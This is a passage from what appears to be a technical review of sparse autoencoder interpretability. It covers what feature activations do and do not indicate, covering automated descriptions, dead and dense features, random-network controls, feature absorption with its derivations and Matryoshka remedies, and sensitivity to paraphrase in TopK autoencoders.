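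The two explanations also predict weak activations on different text. If activation strength tracks confidence, the bridge feature should fire weakly on ambiguous text, such as a mention of "the bridge" before the reader learns which city the story is set in. If it tracks relatedness, the feature should fire weakly on San Francisco's other landmarks even when the text names them outright. Templeton and colleagues report that the feature does appear to respond weakly to such landmarks, so relatedness probably explains some of the weak activations.

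It is unlikely to explain the very weakest activations. Templeton and colleagues observed that setting coefficients below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error, which suggests that the smallest coefficients contribute little to reconstructing the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on a second one-layer model that differed from the first only in its random seed. Its Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.91 with the original but was more specific at low activation strengths. If the weak activations were part of how such a network has to represent Arabic, we would expect them in both models. They look more like accidents of a particular training run, though the comparison doesn't show whether that run was the network's or the autoencoder's.

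The JumpReLU rule builds a threshold of this kind into the autoencoder. This should make an active feature better evidence for its label, but also turn some correct weak activations into zeros.

### Whether strength measures degree

A larger coefficient means the labelled concept is more likely to be present, not that the text contains more of it. For example, a coefficient of 8 on an Arabic feature doesn't mean the text is twice as Arabic as text with a coefficient of 4. One reason for caution, already known from sparse coding theory, is that a penalty shrinks each coefficient by an amount that depends on which other features are active.

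The size of a coefficient can also help identify which of several concepts is present. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, recorded how strongly features of Gemma-2-2B were active on news articles about world affairs, sports, business and science. Some features had nearly the same range of coefficients for all four topics, while others were active on several topics at clearly different strengths. If a feature is usually near 50 on sports articles and near 100 on business articles, a coefficient of 95 is evidence for business. Someone who had labelled the feature "sports" from a few examples would interpret that coefficient as a sign that the article is strongly about sports.

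Formally, let f(x | c) be the density of coefficients at x for articles on topic c. If all topics are equally common, the probability that an article with coefficient x is about c is

P(c | x) = f(x | c) / (sum of f(x | c′) over all topics c′)

This probability can rise and then fall as x grows, so it need not follow the order of the coefficients at all.

Fereidouni and colleagues measure the overlap between topics with a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the distributions for all topics are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On the news articles, the average score was 0.37 for the network's own neurons, 0.65 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. On texts labelled with six emotions, the autoencoders separated the emotions much less clearly, scoring 0.43 and 0.45, compared with 0.32 for the neurons.

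The scoring rule may inflate the autoencoders' scores somewhat. It gives a 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one topic, and a feature that is active on only a few texts could meet that condition by chance.

Strong average activation doesn't single out one concept either. For each of four parts of speech, Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 features with the highest mean coefficients. With the smaller autoencoder, about 18% of the listed features appeared on all four lists, compared with about 38% for neurons. The shared features could represent something that most words have in common, or something unrelated to grammar, and a high coefficient wouldn't identify the part of speech in either case.

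### Automated descriptions

Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so researchers have language models write the labels and test them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the common methods. In simulation, which Steven Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, one model writes a description from examples, and a model then uses the description to predict the unit's activation at each token. The score depends on how well the predictions correlate with the real values. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and in 2024 Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that take less. In detection, the model picks out the texts that contain a token on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it is given texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens.

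Detection and fuzzing only test whether the feature is active, so a description could pass both and still be useless for predicting the size of the coefficient.

A description may fit a feature's strongest examples and fail on the rest, so the choice of test examples matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions on examples with a range of strengths. GPT-4o mini described each of 200 random features of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B from up to 15 of the feature's strongest examples. A second copy of GPT-4o mini then used the description to sort 100 new texts: 50 that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that did not. It was right 90% of the time on average. Descriptions based on strong examples evidently fit many weaker ones too.

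But the test is fairly easy, because the inactive texts are random. The description "famous places" would distinguish texts that activate the bridge feature from random web pages about as well as "Golden Gate Bridge" would. A harder test would use inactive texts about other bridges.

The even split also hides the effect of the feature's rarity. Suppose the sorting is 90% accurate both on texts where the feature is active and on texts where it isn't, and the feature is active on 1% of all texts. Out of 10,000 texts, the description would fit 90 of the 100 where the feature is active and 990 of the 9,900 where it isn't, so the feature would be active on only about 8% of the texts that fit its description.

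Descriptions of individual features can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked for the single feature that best predicted the labels in each dataset in a collection, and had GPT-4o describe it. Some descriptions were incorrect, and some features seemed unrelated to the subject of their dataset. In a dataset about whether historical figures were male, one of the features that did make sense was active on references to women, so its activity is evidence that the labelled concept, "male", is absent.

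### Features that are almost never active

Dead features have no examples to read. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, 2% of features were dead in the smallest, about 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest had eight times as many features as the middle one, but by these figures only about four times as many live ones, roughly 12 million compared with 2.7 million.

Some of the features they counted as dead may just be rare, since they checked only ten million tokens. If a concept occurs independently and on average once per ten million tokens, there is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't contain it. Even a feature that responded perfectly to the concept would then look dead, so whether a feature counts as dead always depends on the sample.

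Changes to training can make dead features much less common. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder rows of features that had been inactive for many training steps, matching them to activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Korznikov and colleagues report that only 0.1% of the features in their fully trained autoencoders were dead, which they define as active on fewer than one token in a million. But their dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features, against 34 million in the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, so their result doesn't show that the problem is solved at that size.

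An autoencoder with live features may still have none for rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 concepts and gave each autoencoder 3,200 features. The most common concept was present in about one vector in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, and TopK recovered 43%. In all four, almost all the recovered concepts were common ones.

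### Features that are active much of the time

Dense features are at the other extreme. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines them as features active on more than 10% of tokens. There are few of them, but they account for many of the features active on a typical token. A hundred dense features, for example, contribute more than ten active features to the average token.

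Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features reflect something in the network or are a by-product of training the autoencoder. Using layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, they removed the part of each activation vector that lies in the span of the dense features' directions, then trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the span of an equal number of ordinary features, the new autoencoder learned dense features as before. Dense features therefore come from something in the activation vectors.

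Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder rows and nearly opposite decoder directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each feature with every other one, multiplied the cosine similarity of their encoder rows by that of their decoder directions, and took the highest product. Two exact opposites would score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most of the features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Such a pair covers both directions along one line, so whether one member is active mainly indicates whether some quantity is above or below a cutoff. The quantity may always be present.

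Sun and colleagues could identify what some of these quantities are:

| Type | What it appears to track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text |
| Context-binding | The idea currently under discussion, which differs from text to text |
| Nullspace | In some cases, how uncertain the network is about the next token |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
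| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activation vectors vary most |

A reader could not identify most of these from their top examples. The strongest examples of a position feature might be any words that appear far into a paragraph. Sun and colleagues found position features by correlating the vector's component along each feature's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. The paragraph features did not respond to line breaks added only for formatting, which suggests that they track real paragraphs.

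The context-binding features are a more serious problem for labelling. In one text, a pair of them seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. An active feature had a fairly definite meaning within each text, but there may be no label that fits both, except something like "the topic that is now in focus". Sun and colleagues also steered the network with these features, and a language model judged which examples the resulting text resembled. The judgement was unclear in about 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The researchers acknowledge that the features could still represent some general property that is hard to put into words.

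More than half of the dense features remain unexplained, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts. On current evidence, one can usually infer little about the subject of the text from a positive coefficient on a dense feature.

### Random networks

Coherent examples could also come from the text rather than from what the network has learned. To test this, Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number drawn to match the mean and variance of the original weights. In another, they kept the trained input token vectors and randomized the other weights. In a third, they used the model as it was before any training. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder by fuzzing.

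For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector. In the other random versions, a token always enters the network as the same vector, so a feature can learn to detect it.

Heap and colleagues use a simple model to show why random weights need not destroy such structure. If x = Dz + noise, where D is a dictionary and z a sparse code, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + noise, which changes the dictionary but keeps the same code z. In further experiments, random nonlinear layers even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes to the results for language models.

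The features of the random networks were simpler. Heap and colleagues measured each feature's complexity by the entropy of its activation over different tokens, which is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. The entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in later layers.

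Two other studies did find a difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues' automated scores clearly separated the two for a one-layer model, which fits Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap was larger for small Pythia models than for large ones. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where rare words already provide sparse and meaningful units. They also stress that their result is about the scores and does not imply that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

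The random-network control does not weaken the inference from an active feature to the text. If a feature of a random network is active only on the word "Tuesday", its activity is excellent evidence that the word is there. But a high score does not show that the network has learned a concept of Tuesday or uses it.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but made parts of the autoencoder random. One version had fixed random decoder directions, and another had random encoder rows. In a third, called soft-frozen, the decoder directions started out random, and training could change them only if their cosine similarity with the starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. With an L0 of 160, the soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder had an average description score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. They conclude that a high score is not sufficient evidence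 that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

The soft-frozen directions are less random than they sound. Activation vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, nearly 30 times the typical similarity between random directions. The encoder rows, which determine when a feature is active, were also trained without this constraint. Good descriptions are therefore less surprising than they would be for a truly random dictionary.

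Random encoder rows are a more direct test of whether coherent examples require learning, since the threshold is then the only learned part that affects which texts activate a feature. This version did far worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Training the encoder evidently makes features easier to describe. Still, with tens of thousands of random rows, thousands may match a recognisable topic by luck, so a few well-chosen examples prove little about how an autoencoder was trained. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

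Some examples are much harder to attribute to chance or to single words. Templeton and colleagues tested the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in every language. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. The bridge's names share hardly any tokens across these languages, so there is no reason to expect a random network to give them similar activation vectors.

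## Features that stay silent when their concept is present

Researchers can't find the tokens a feature misses by examining only the tokens where it is active. They need a concept whose presence they can establish without the autoencoder, and evidence that the activation vector encodes that concept. Without this evidence, an inactive feature might just mean that the network has not encoded the concept at that layer.

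### Words that start with S

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied the first letter of a word, which can be checked from its spelling. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses one weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. If a probe correctly classifies a word it wasn't trained on as starting with S, the vector carries that information.

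Next, they compared the probe for each letter with every encoder row to find the feature that best tracked that letter. Usually one feature stood out, or at most a few. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

None of these autoencoders matched the probes. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and the reverse when it was high. The artificial benchmark with 16,384 concepts showed the same tradeoff. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second, but the best L0 differed between letters.

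One layer-3 feature looked like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although a probe for words starting with S classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature that responds to variants of "short", such as "SHORT", was active instead. This feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S feature's. But its coefficient on "short" was about five times the S feature's typical coefficient, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the S feature typically does.

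That overlap could have been an accident of the probe, or the model might compute the first letter from the word's identity without using a separate S direction. Chanin and colleagues tested this by setting the "short" feature to zero and measuring how far the score for the letter S fell relative to the other letters. It fell far more than when they zeroed any other feature. When they removed the S direction from the "short" feature and repeated the test, the effect almost vanished. If the model had been using the rest of the feature's direction, removing the S part should have made little difference.

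This is called absorption because the more specific feature has taken over part of the general feature's direction. With an activation of zero, the S feature adds nothing to the reconstruction, but the word still starts with S.

### Why training leaves gaps

Suppose a parent concept and a child concept have perpendicular directions p and c of length one, and the child never occurs without the parent. For example, the parent could be "starts with S" and the child "the word is short". Activation vectors then contain p alone or p + c. The natural dictionary has the atoms p and c. Another dictionary keeps p but replaces c with the combined direction (p + c)/√2:

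| Dictionary | Code for p | Code for p + c | L0 for p + c | Sum of coefficients for p + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both vectors exactly, but the second has a lower training loss because it uses fewer active features and its coefficients have a smaller sum. The parent feature has to be active on p and inactive on p + c. The encoder row p − c achieves this, giving a score of 1 for p and 1 − 1 = 0 for p + c. The row √2·c gives the child feature a score of 0 for p and 1.41 for p + c.

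Training can reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues use a number δ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption, with p − δc as the parent's encoder row and c + δp as the child's decoder direction. They prove that the reconstruction stays exact for every δ while the sparsity penalty falls. Their child direction grows longer than one, which makes the saving look larger than it would be in a standard autoencoder. If we keep its length at one, the coefficients for p + c sum to

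1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This is 2 at δ = 0, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. It falls over the whole range, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

A better encoder would not help, because an exact search with the second dictionary would also leave the parent feature at zero, as in the earlier example of an atom that combines two concepts. Absorption is also hard to notice from the parent feature itself, because its decoder direction is still exactly p and its strongest examples all contain the parent concept. Measures of reconstruction can't detect it either, since both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) makes a similar point about autoencoders applied to compressed models, where 5% of the features can behave incorrectly even with a reconstruction score of 0.99.

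Absorption also appears when an autoencoder is free to learn any weights. Chanin and colleagues trained one with four features on vectors made from four concepts with perpendicular directions. It learned all four concepts when they occurred independently. When the second concept occurred only with the first, the first feature was inactive whenever the second concept was present, and the second feature's direction became a mixture of the two concepts' directions. The other two features were unaffected.

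If the parent's strength varies, the parent feature may stay weakly active:

| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Parent feature | Child feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Whenever the child feature is active, it supplies about 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent feature adds any remainder. When the parent's strength is 0.75, there is no remainder, so the parent feature is zero. A parent coefficient of 0.22 here means that the parent is 0.22 stronger than the child feature already accounts for, not that the parent is weakly present.

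Absorption can also occur when the child concept sometimes appears without the parent. When the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent feature had an activation of 0.67 instead of 1 when both concepts were present. A BatchTopK autoencoder also showed absorption, even though it has no L1 penalty. It limits the number of active features, so leaving the parent inactive allows another feature to be active. That test used a k of 2, but the vectors contained 2.14 concepts on average, so a slightly low L0 may have caused some of the mixing.

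General features can also silence specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this case, in which one "fruit" feature replaces separate features for apple, banana and pear. Suppose k of these children are present, each consisting of a shared direction plus a part of its own with size α. Coding them separately takes k features and leaves no error. Coding only what they share takes one feature and leaves a squared error of kα². With a penalty of λ per active feature, the shared feature is cheaper if λ + kα² is less than kλ, or

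λ > α²k/(k − 1)

Zhang and colleagues derive this boundary, and in their artificial data the switch occurred within 15% of it in all 30 settings they tested. For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two fruits and 0.28 with ten. The apple feature could therefore be inactive in a long list of fruits that includes apples, and in this case the reconstruction lacks the missing detail too.

### Measuring absorption

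To estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first had to rule out simpler explanations for a miss. A wider dictionary may split a concept between several features, such as one for lowercase l and one for uppercase L, and neither should count as failing on the other's words. They therefore added features to the group for a letter as long as each addition raised the F1 by more than 0.03. A word counted as a case of absorption if it met all of these conditions:

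- The probe classified the word correctly, but every feature in the letter's group was inactive.
- Of all the active features, the one with the largest effect on the model's answer had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
- Setting that feature to zero lowered the correct letter's score by at least 1.0 more than doing so with any other feature.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. It rose as the dictionaries got wider and as L0 got lower, with no obvious pattern across layers. Both trends fit the derivation, because a wider dictionary has more room for features like the one for "short", and a stricter limit on active features increases the benefit of silencing the parent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B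 and Llama 3.2 1B.

The rate is probably too low, because it leaves out cases in which several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature is still weakly active. It also can't be measured in the last third of Gemma-2-2B's layers. After about layer 17, the model has already copied the letter from the word to the position where it will answer, so changing features at the word no longer has much effect.

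Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, changed the measure to avoid these problems. Let u be the probe's direction, with length one. A feature's contribution to the letter is its coefficient times the dot product of its decoder direction with u. Let M be the total contribution of the main features for the letter, and A the total contribution of all other features that contribute positively. If M is less than the activation vector's own component along u, the word's score is

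A/(A + M)

Otherwise the score is zero. For example, if the vector's component along u is 10, the main feature contributes 2 and other features contribute 6, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. SAEBench averages the score over the words the probe classifies correctly and plots one minus this average, so higher is better.

This measure works at every layer and includes partial absorption, but it doesn't show how often a feature is inactive. An average of 0.5 could come from a main feature that is inactive on half of the words and works perfectly on the rest, or from one that is active on every word but contributes only half of the direction. In the first case, a zero activation would be unreliable evidence that the concept is absent, while in the second it would be perfectly reliable.

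The default settings also count any positive contribution, however small, so a feature that overlaps with the probe by accident raises the score as much as one that has absorbed the same amount of the letter's direction. The test no longer checks whether the model uses that contribution. If the main feature contributes only a little and no other feature contributes anything, the score is zero, so an autoencoder that barely represents the letter can appear free of absorption. The test still covers only first letters, which may not be typical of the concepts people want to monitor.

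*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses some of this by reporting two measures. One is an average share like SAEBench's. The other, full absorption, requires the main features to be practically zero and a single other feature to supply at least 40% of the vector's component along the probe. The paper also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

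Across the more than 200 autoencoders in SAEBench, absorption again increased with width and decreased with L0. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption got worse even though reconstruction and automated descriptions generally improved. Choosing an autoencoder by those two measures could therefore yield features that are easier to describe but more often inactive when their concept is present.

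### Matryoshka autoencoders and other remedies

The most successful remedy so far is the Matryoshka autoencoder. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the dictionary into nested groups. In their main experiment, the first group has 2,048 features, the second has those plus 4,096 more, and so on up to the full 65,536. Each group must reconstruct the activation vector using only its own features, and the loss adds up the errors of all the groups.

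In the parent and child example, suppose the parent feature is in the first group and the child feature is only in the second. On p + c, the first group has a squared error of 1 if the parent is active and 2 if it is inactive, because the group then reconstructs nothing. Silencing the parent therefore adds 1 to the error, but it lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ if that penalty applies once to the whole code. Absorption then lowers the total loss only if λ is above 1.7.

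Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial concepts arranged in a tree, where the Matryoshka autoencoder kept parent features active and a standard one did not. They then used a small model trained on children's stories. A standard autoencoder with 300 features had a feature for female words that was active on "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In one with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 features also had a separate feature for each name, but its general feature for female words was still active on both.

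On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka autoencoder and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka autoencoder needed an average of only one feature per letter, against three for BatchTopK, but it explained 70% of the variance in the activation vectors instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. These drawbacks seem minor for anyone who wants to know what a feature's zero activation means, though Karvonen and colleagues found that the design's advantages often disappeared when L0 was above 200. The Matryoshka autoencoder also had the best F1 on the artificial benchmark with 16,384 concepts, many of them in trees, so its success isn't limited to first letters.

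Matryoshka training protects a parent feature only from child features outside its group. If a parent and its child are both in the last group, which adds almost 35,000 features, training still favors silencing the parent. The first group is also a small dictionary, so it might be prone to hedging, where features mix concepts because the dictionary has too few features.

Another option is to tie the weights, so that each feature's encoder row and decoder direction are the same vector. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) says this can prevent absorption. In the example, absorption requires the parent feature to have p − c as its encoder row but p as its decoder direction, which tied weights rule out. A child feature with the direction (p + c)/√2 would also have a score of 0.71 on p alone, so it would be active when the child concept is absent. But tied weights also prevent the encoder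 from correcting for overlap between directions, so they may replace some misses with false activations.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead uses matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time, to represent hierarchies. Sequential selection alone can't make a silent parent feature active again. If the dictionary already contains (p + c)/√2, matching pursuit picks that atom first for p + c, which reconstructs the input exactly, and the parent's own feature stays silent. The method would have to learn a better dictionary, but the matching pursuit autoencoder in the 16,384-concept benchmark had low F1 scores.

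### Reading several features together

Absorption moves information to another feature without destroying it. In the example, the parent is present whenever either feature is active, and its exact strength is the parent coefficient plus 0.71 times the child coefficient. One could therefore accept gaps in single features and read a group of features together.

Sparse probing tests how well a small number of units can detect a concept. Wes Gurnee and colleagues developed it for neurons in 2023. A researcher picks the k units that best distinguish texts with a labelled concept from texts without it, then trains a classifier only on those. If one feature tracked the concept perfectly, adding more would not improve the classifier's accuracy.

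*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports results for a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using two versions of a SAEBench test. The original has 35 tasks, such as recognising a person's profession or the language of a text. The newer version, sae-probes, has 113 datasets and fits the classifier more carefully.

| Test | Accuracy with one feature | Accuracy with five features |
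|---|---|---|
| Original, 35 tasks | 72.2% | 85.2% |
| sae-probes, 113 datasets | 76.3% | 80.0% |

Using five features instead of the best single feature removed almost half of the errors in the first test but only about a sixth in the second. Both gains are far larger than the variation between repeated runs, whose standard deviation was at most 0.9 percentage points. So when the best single feature gives the wrong answer, other features often carry information that would correct it.

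This doesn't show that absorption caused the errors. A concept such as "journalist" may not have its own feature, and the five features might respond to newspapers, interviews and other related subjects. The original test also averages each coefficient over a whole text, so it provides little evidence about whether a feature is active on a particular token.

Adding a few features would not make up for much absorption anyway. Suppose 1,000 words start with S and the S feature fails to fire on 100 of them, each of which has its own feature. Adding four of those features would raise recall only from 90% to 90.4%. A classifier with a small k would therefore be unlikely to include them, and would do better with a second broad feature if there is one. It would need all 100 features to catch every missed word.

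Reading the whole code recovers nearly everything, at least on easy tasks. In the comparison by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, classifiers were only one percentage point less accurate on the codes of a TopK autoencoder than on the activation vectors. But training these classifiers requires labelled examples, and someone who has those can train a probe on the activation vectors instead.

Features that have absorbed parts of a concept are harder to find when labels are scarce. Chanin and colleagues mention bias and deceptive behaviour as concepts that people may want a feature to detect reliably. To find the features that have absorbed parts of "deception", a user would need examples of the kinds of deception that the main feature misses.

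## Features that switch off when the wording changes

Tests with labelled concepts, such as first letters, cannot check features for concepts that nobody has labelled. For those features, researchers can write new texts that resemble ones where the feature is active, then count how often it is active on the new texts.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 texts are about a certain bridge, and that a feature labelled with the bridge's name is active on 60 of them and on five other texts:

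| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 60 | 40 |
| Concept absent | 5 | 895 |

Specificity, calculated from the left column, is 60 out of 65, or 92%. Sensitivity, calculated from the top row, is 60 out of 100, or 60%.

For most features, nobody can list all the texts that contain the concept, so the definition has to start from the feature instead. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, define the sensitivity of feature i as

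Sᵢ = the average, over texts x where feature i is active, of P(feature i is active on x′)

where x′ is a random paraphrase of x. If a feature is active on four texts, and on 90%, 80%, 60% and 10% of their respective paraphrases, its sensitivity is 60%.

This number can be higher than the one from the table. Suppose a feature is active on every text about the bridge's history, however worded, but on none about its traffic. Its sensitivity would be 100% by this definition. So even when a feature with high sensitivity is at zero, the concept may still be present.

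### New texts modelled on a feature's examples

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features on newly written texts instead of paraphrases. For each feature, they collected 15 excerpts where it was active, including the ten where it was most active. Each excerpt contained the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts meant to keep what the excerpts had in common and to vary in the same ways. The feature's score is the share of these texts on which it is active.

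The model was deliberately given no description of the feature. In early trials, adding an automated description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. If a feature tracks one bridge perfectly but is labeled "monuments", a test based on the label would give the feature a low score because the label is too broad.

The researchers tested only features with at least 15 examples in a sample of two million tokens. They also required each feature to stay active on at least 90% of its own excerpts after they cut away the surrounding text. This second condition excluded 51% of the features in autoencoders with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. It favours features that respond to short patterns over features that depend on something several sentences back. In 112 smaller autoencoders, average sensitivity was 0.83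 before this filter and 0.98 after it. Some of the excluded features may have scored badly only because the new texts were too short to include the context they depend on.

In one Gemma Scope autoencoder with a million features, 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features passed both conditions, and most of them had high sensitivity. Automated descriptions of 1,347 of these features scored at least 0.9. But 82 of the 1,347, or 6%, had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 were at 0.2 or less. Eight were inactive on all ten new texts, three of them probably because the texts began with the words that should have activated the feature, leaving no context before them. Because the filter had already removed most of the sample, 6% is not an estimate for all the autoencoder's features.

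A feature might also stay inactive because GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the pattern. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a feature's real examples, without telling them where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the 62 texts that the features missed to be "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate the feature. They rated only one missed text "unrelated". This is good evidence that bad texts did not cause most of the misses, but the 83% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way because it comes from only 24 texts. The raters, who included one of the researchers, could also judge only similarities that people notice.

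Wider autoencoders had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features are active, and it appeared in all seven autoencoder designs they tested. Absorption is one likely cause, since it also gets worse with width. But the Matryoshka design, which greatly reduces absorption, showed the decline too, so there may be other causes.

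### Paraphrases and the number of active features

Huang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on single-token vectors from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. These autoencoders keep only the k highest-scoring features for each vector. For the sensitivity test, GPT-4o paraphrased short passages, and people checked that the meaning stayed the same. The researchers averaged each passage's activation vectors into one vector before encoding it.

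Huang and colleagues grouped features by how often they are active. "Rare" features were active on 0.5% to 5% of vectors in a separate sample, and "common" ones on at least half. In the widest dictionary, about 2,600 features were rare and 24 were common. Nearly three quarters of the live features were active on less than 0.5% of vectors, and the averages exclude these because there was too little data on them.

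To separate the effect of width from that of k, they trained autoencoders with every combination of three widths and three values of k. As k rose from 32 to 64 to 128, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.591 to 0.497. Width made almost no difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as k rose, and at the largest width the squared error fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Selecting k by reconstruction alone would therefore have meant choosing the autoencoders with the least sensitive rare features.

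Tian and colleagues found the opposite relationship. At a given width, autoencoders with more active features had higher sensitivity. The two results may be compatible, because raising k changes which activations the average includes. For example, the feature ranked 100th counts as active when k is 128 but not when k is 32. These extra activations are weak and likely to disappear under a paraphrase, so the average can fall even if the top 32 features are as stable as before. Tian and colleagues based most of their texts on each feature's strongest examples, and a feature can more easily count as active on such texts when k is larger. This explanation still needs testing, for example by following the same highly ranked features as k changes.

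Averaging the vectors also makes the sensitivity figures hard to interpret. In a related measurement with k = 128, rare features that were active on a passage were active on 69% of its paraphrases, but also on 45% of paraphrases of unrelated passages. These features are active on at most 5% of vectors in ordinary use, so 45% is surprisingly high. This is probably because a vector averaged over dozens of tokens contains a little of many concepts. A sensitivity of 0.69 is therefore much less impressive than it would be if the rate on unrelated text were 5%. Features may also behave differently on single tokens.

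### Losing a place in the ranking

A paraphrase can cause rank interference, in which a TopK feature becomes inactive because others outscore it. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest-scoring features are these:

| Feature | Score on the original | Score on the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| B | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| C | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| D | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Features A, B and C are active on the original wording. On the paraphrase, the activation vector matches C's encoder row as well as before, but it now matches D's row better, so D replaces C among the active features and C's coefficient drops from 2.1 to zero.

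Huang and colleagues call a feature's distance from the cutoff its active margin:

mᵢ(x) = aᵢ(x) − (the kth-highest score among the other features)

where aᵢ(x) is the feature's own score. C's margin is 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1 on the original and 2.1 − 2.3 = −0.2 on the paraphrase. In general, a feature leaves the top k when the paraphrase lowers its margin by more than the margin it started with. A feature with a margin of 3 would have survived the change that removed C.

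A feature also becomes inactive if its score is no longer positive, even if it is still among the k highest. In this case, the encoder's evidence for the feature has disappeared.

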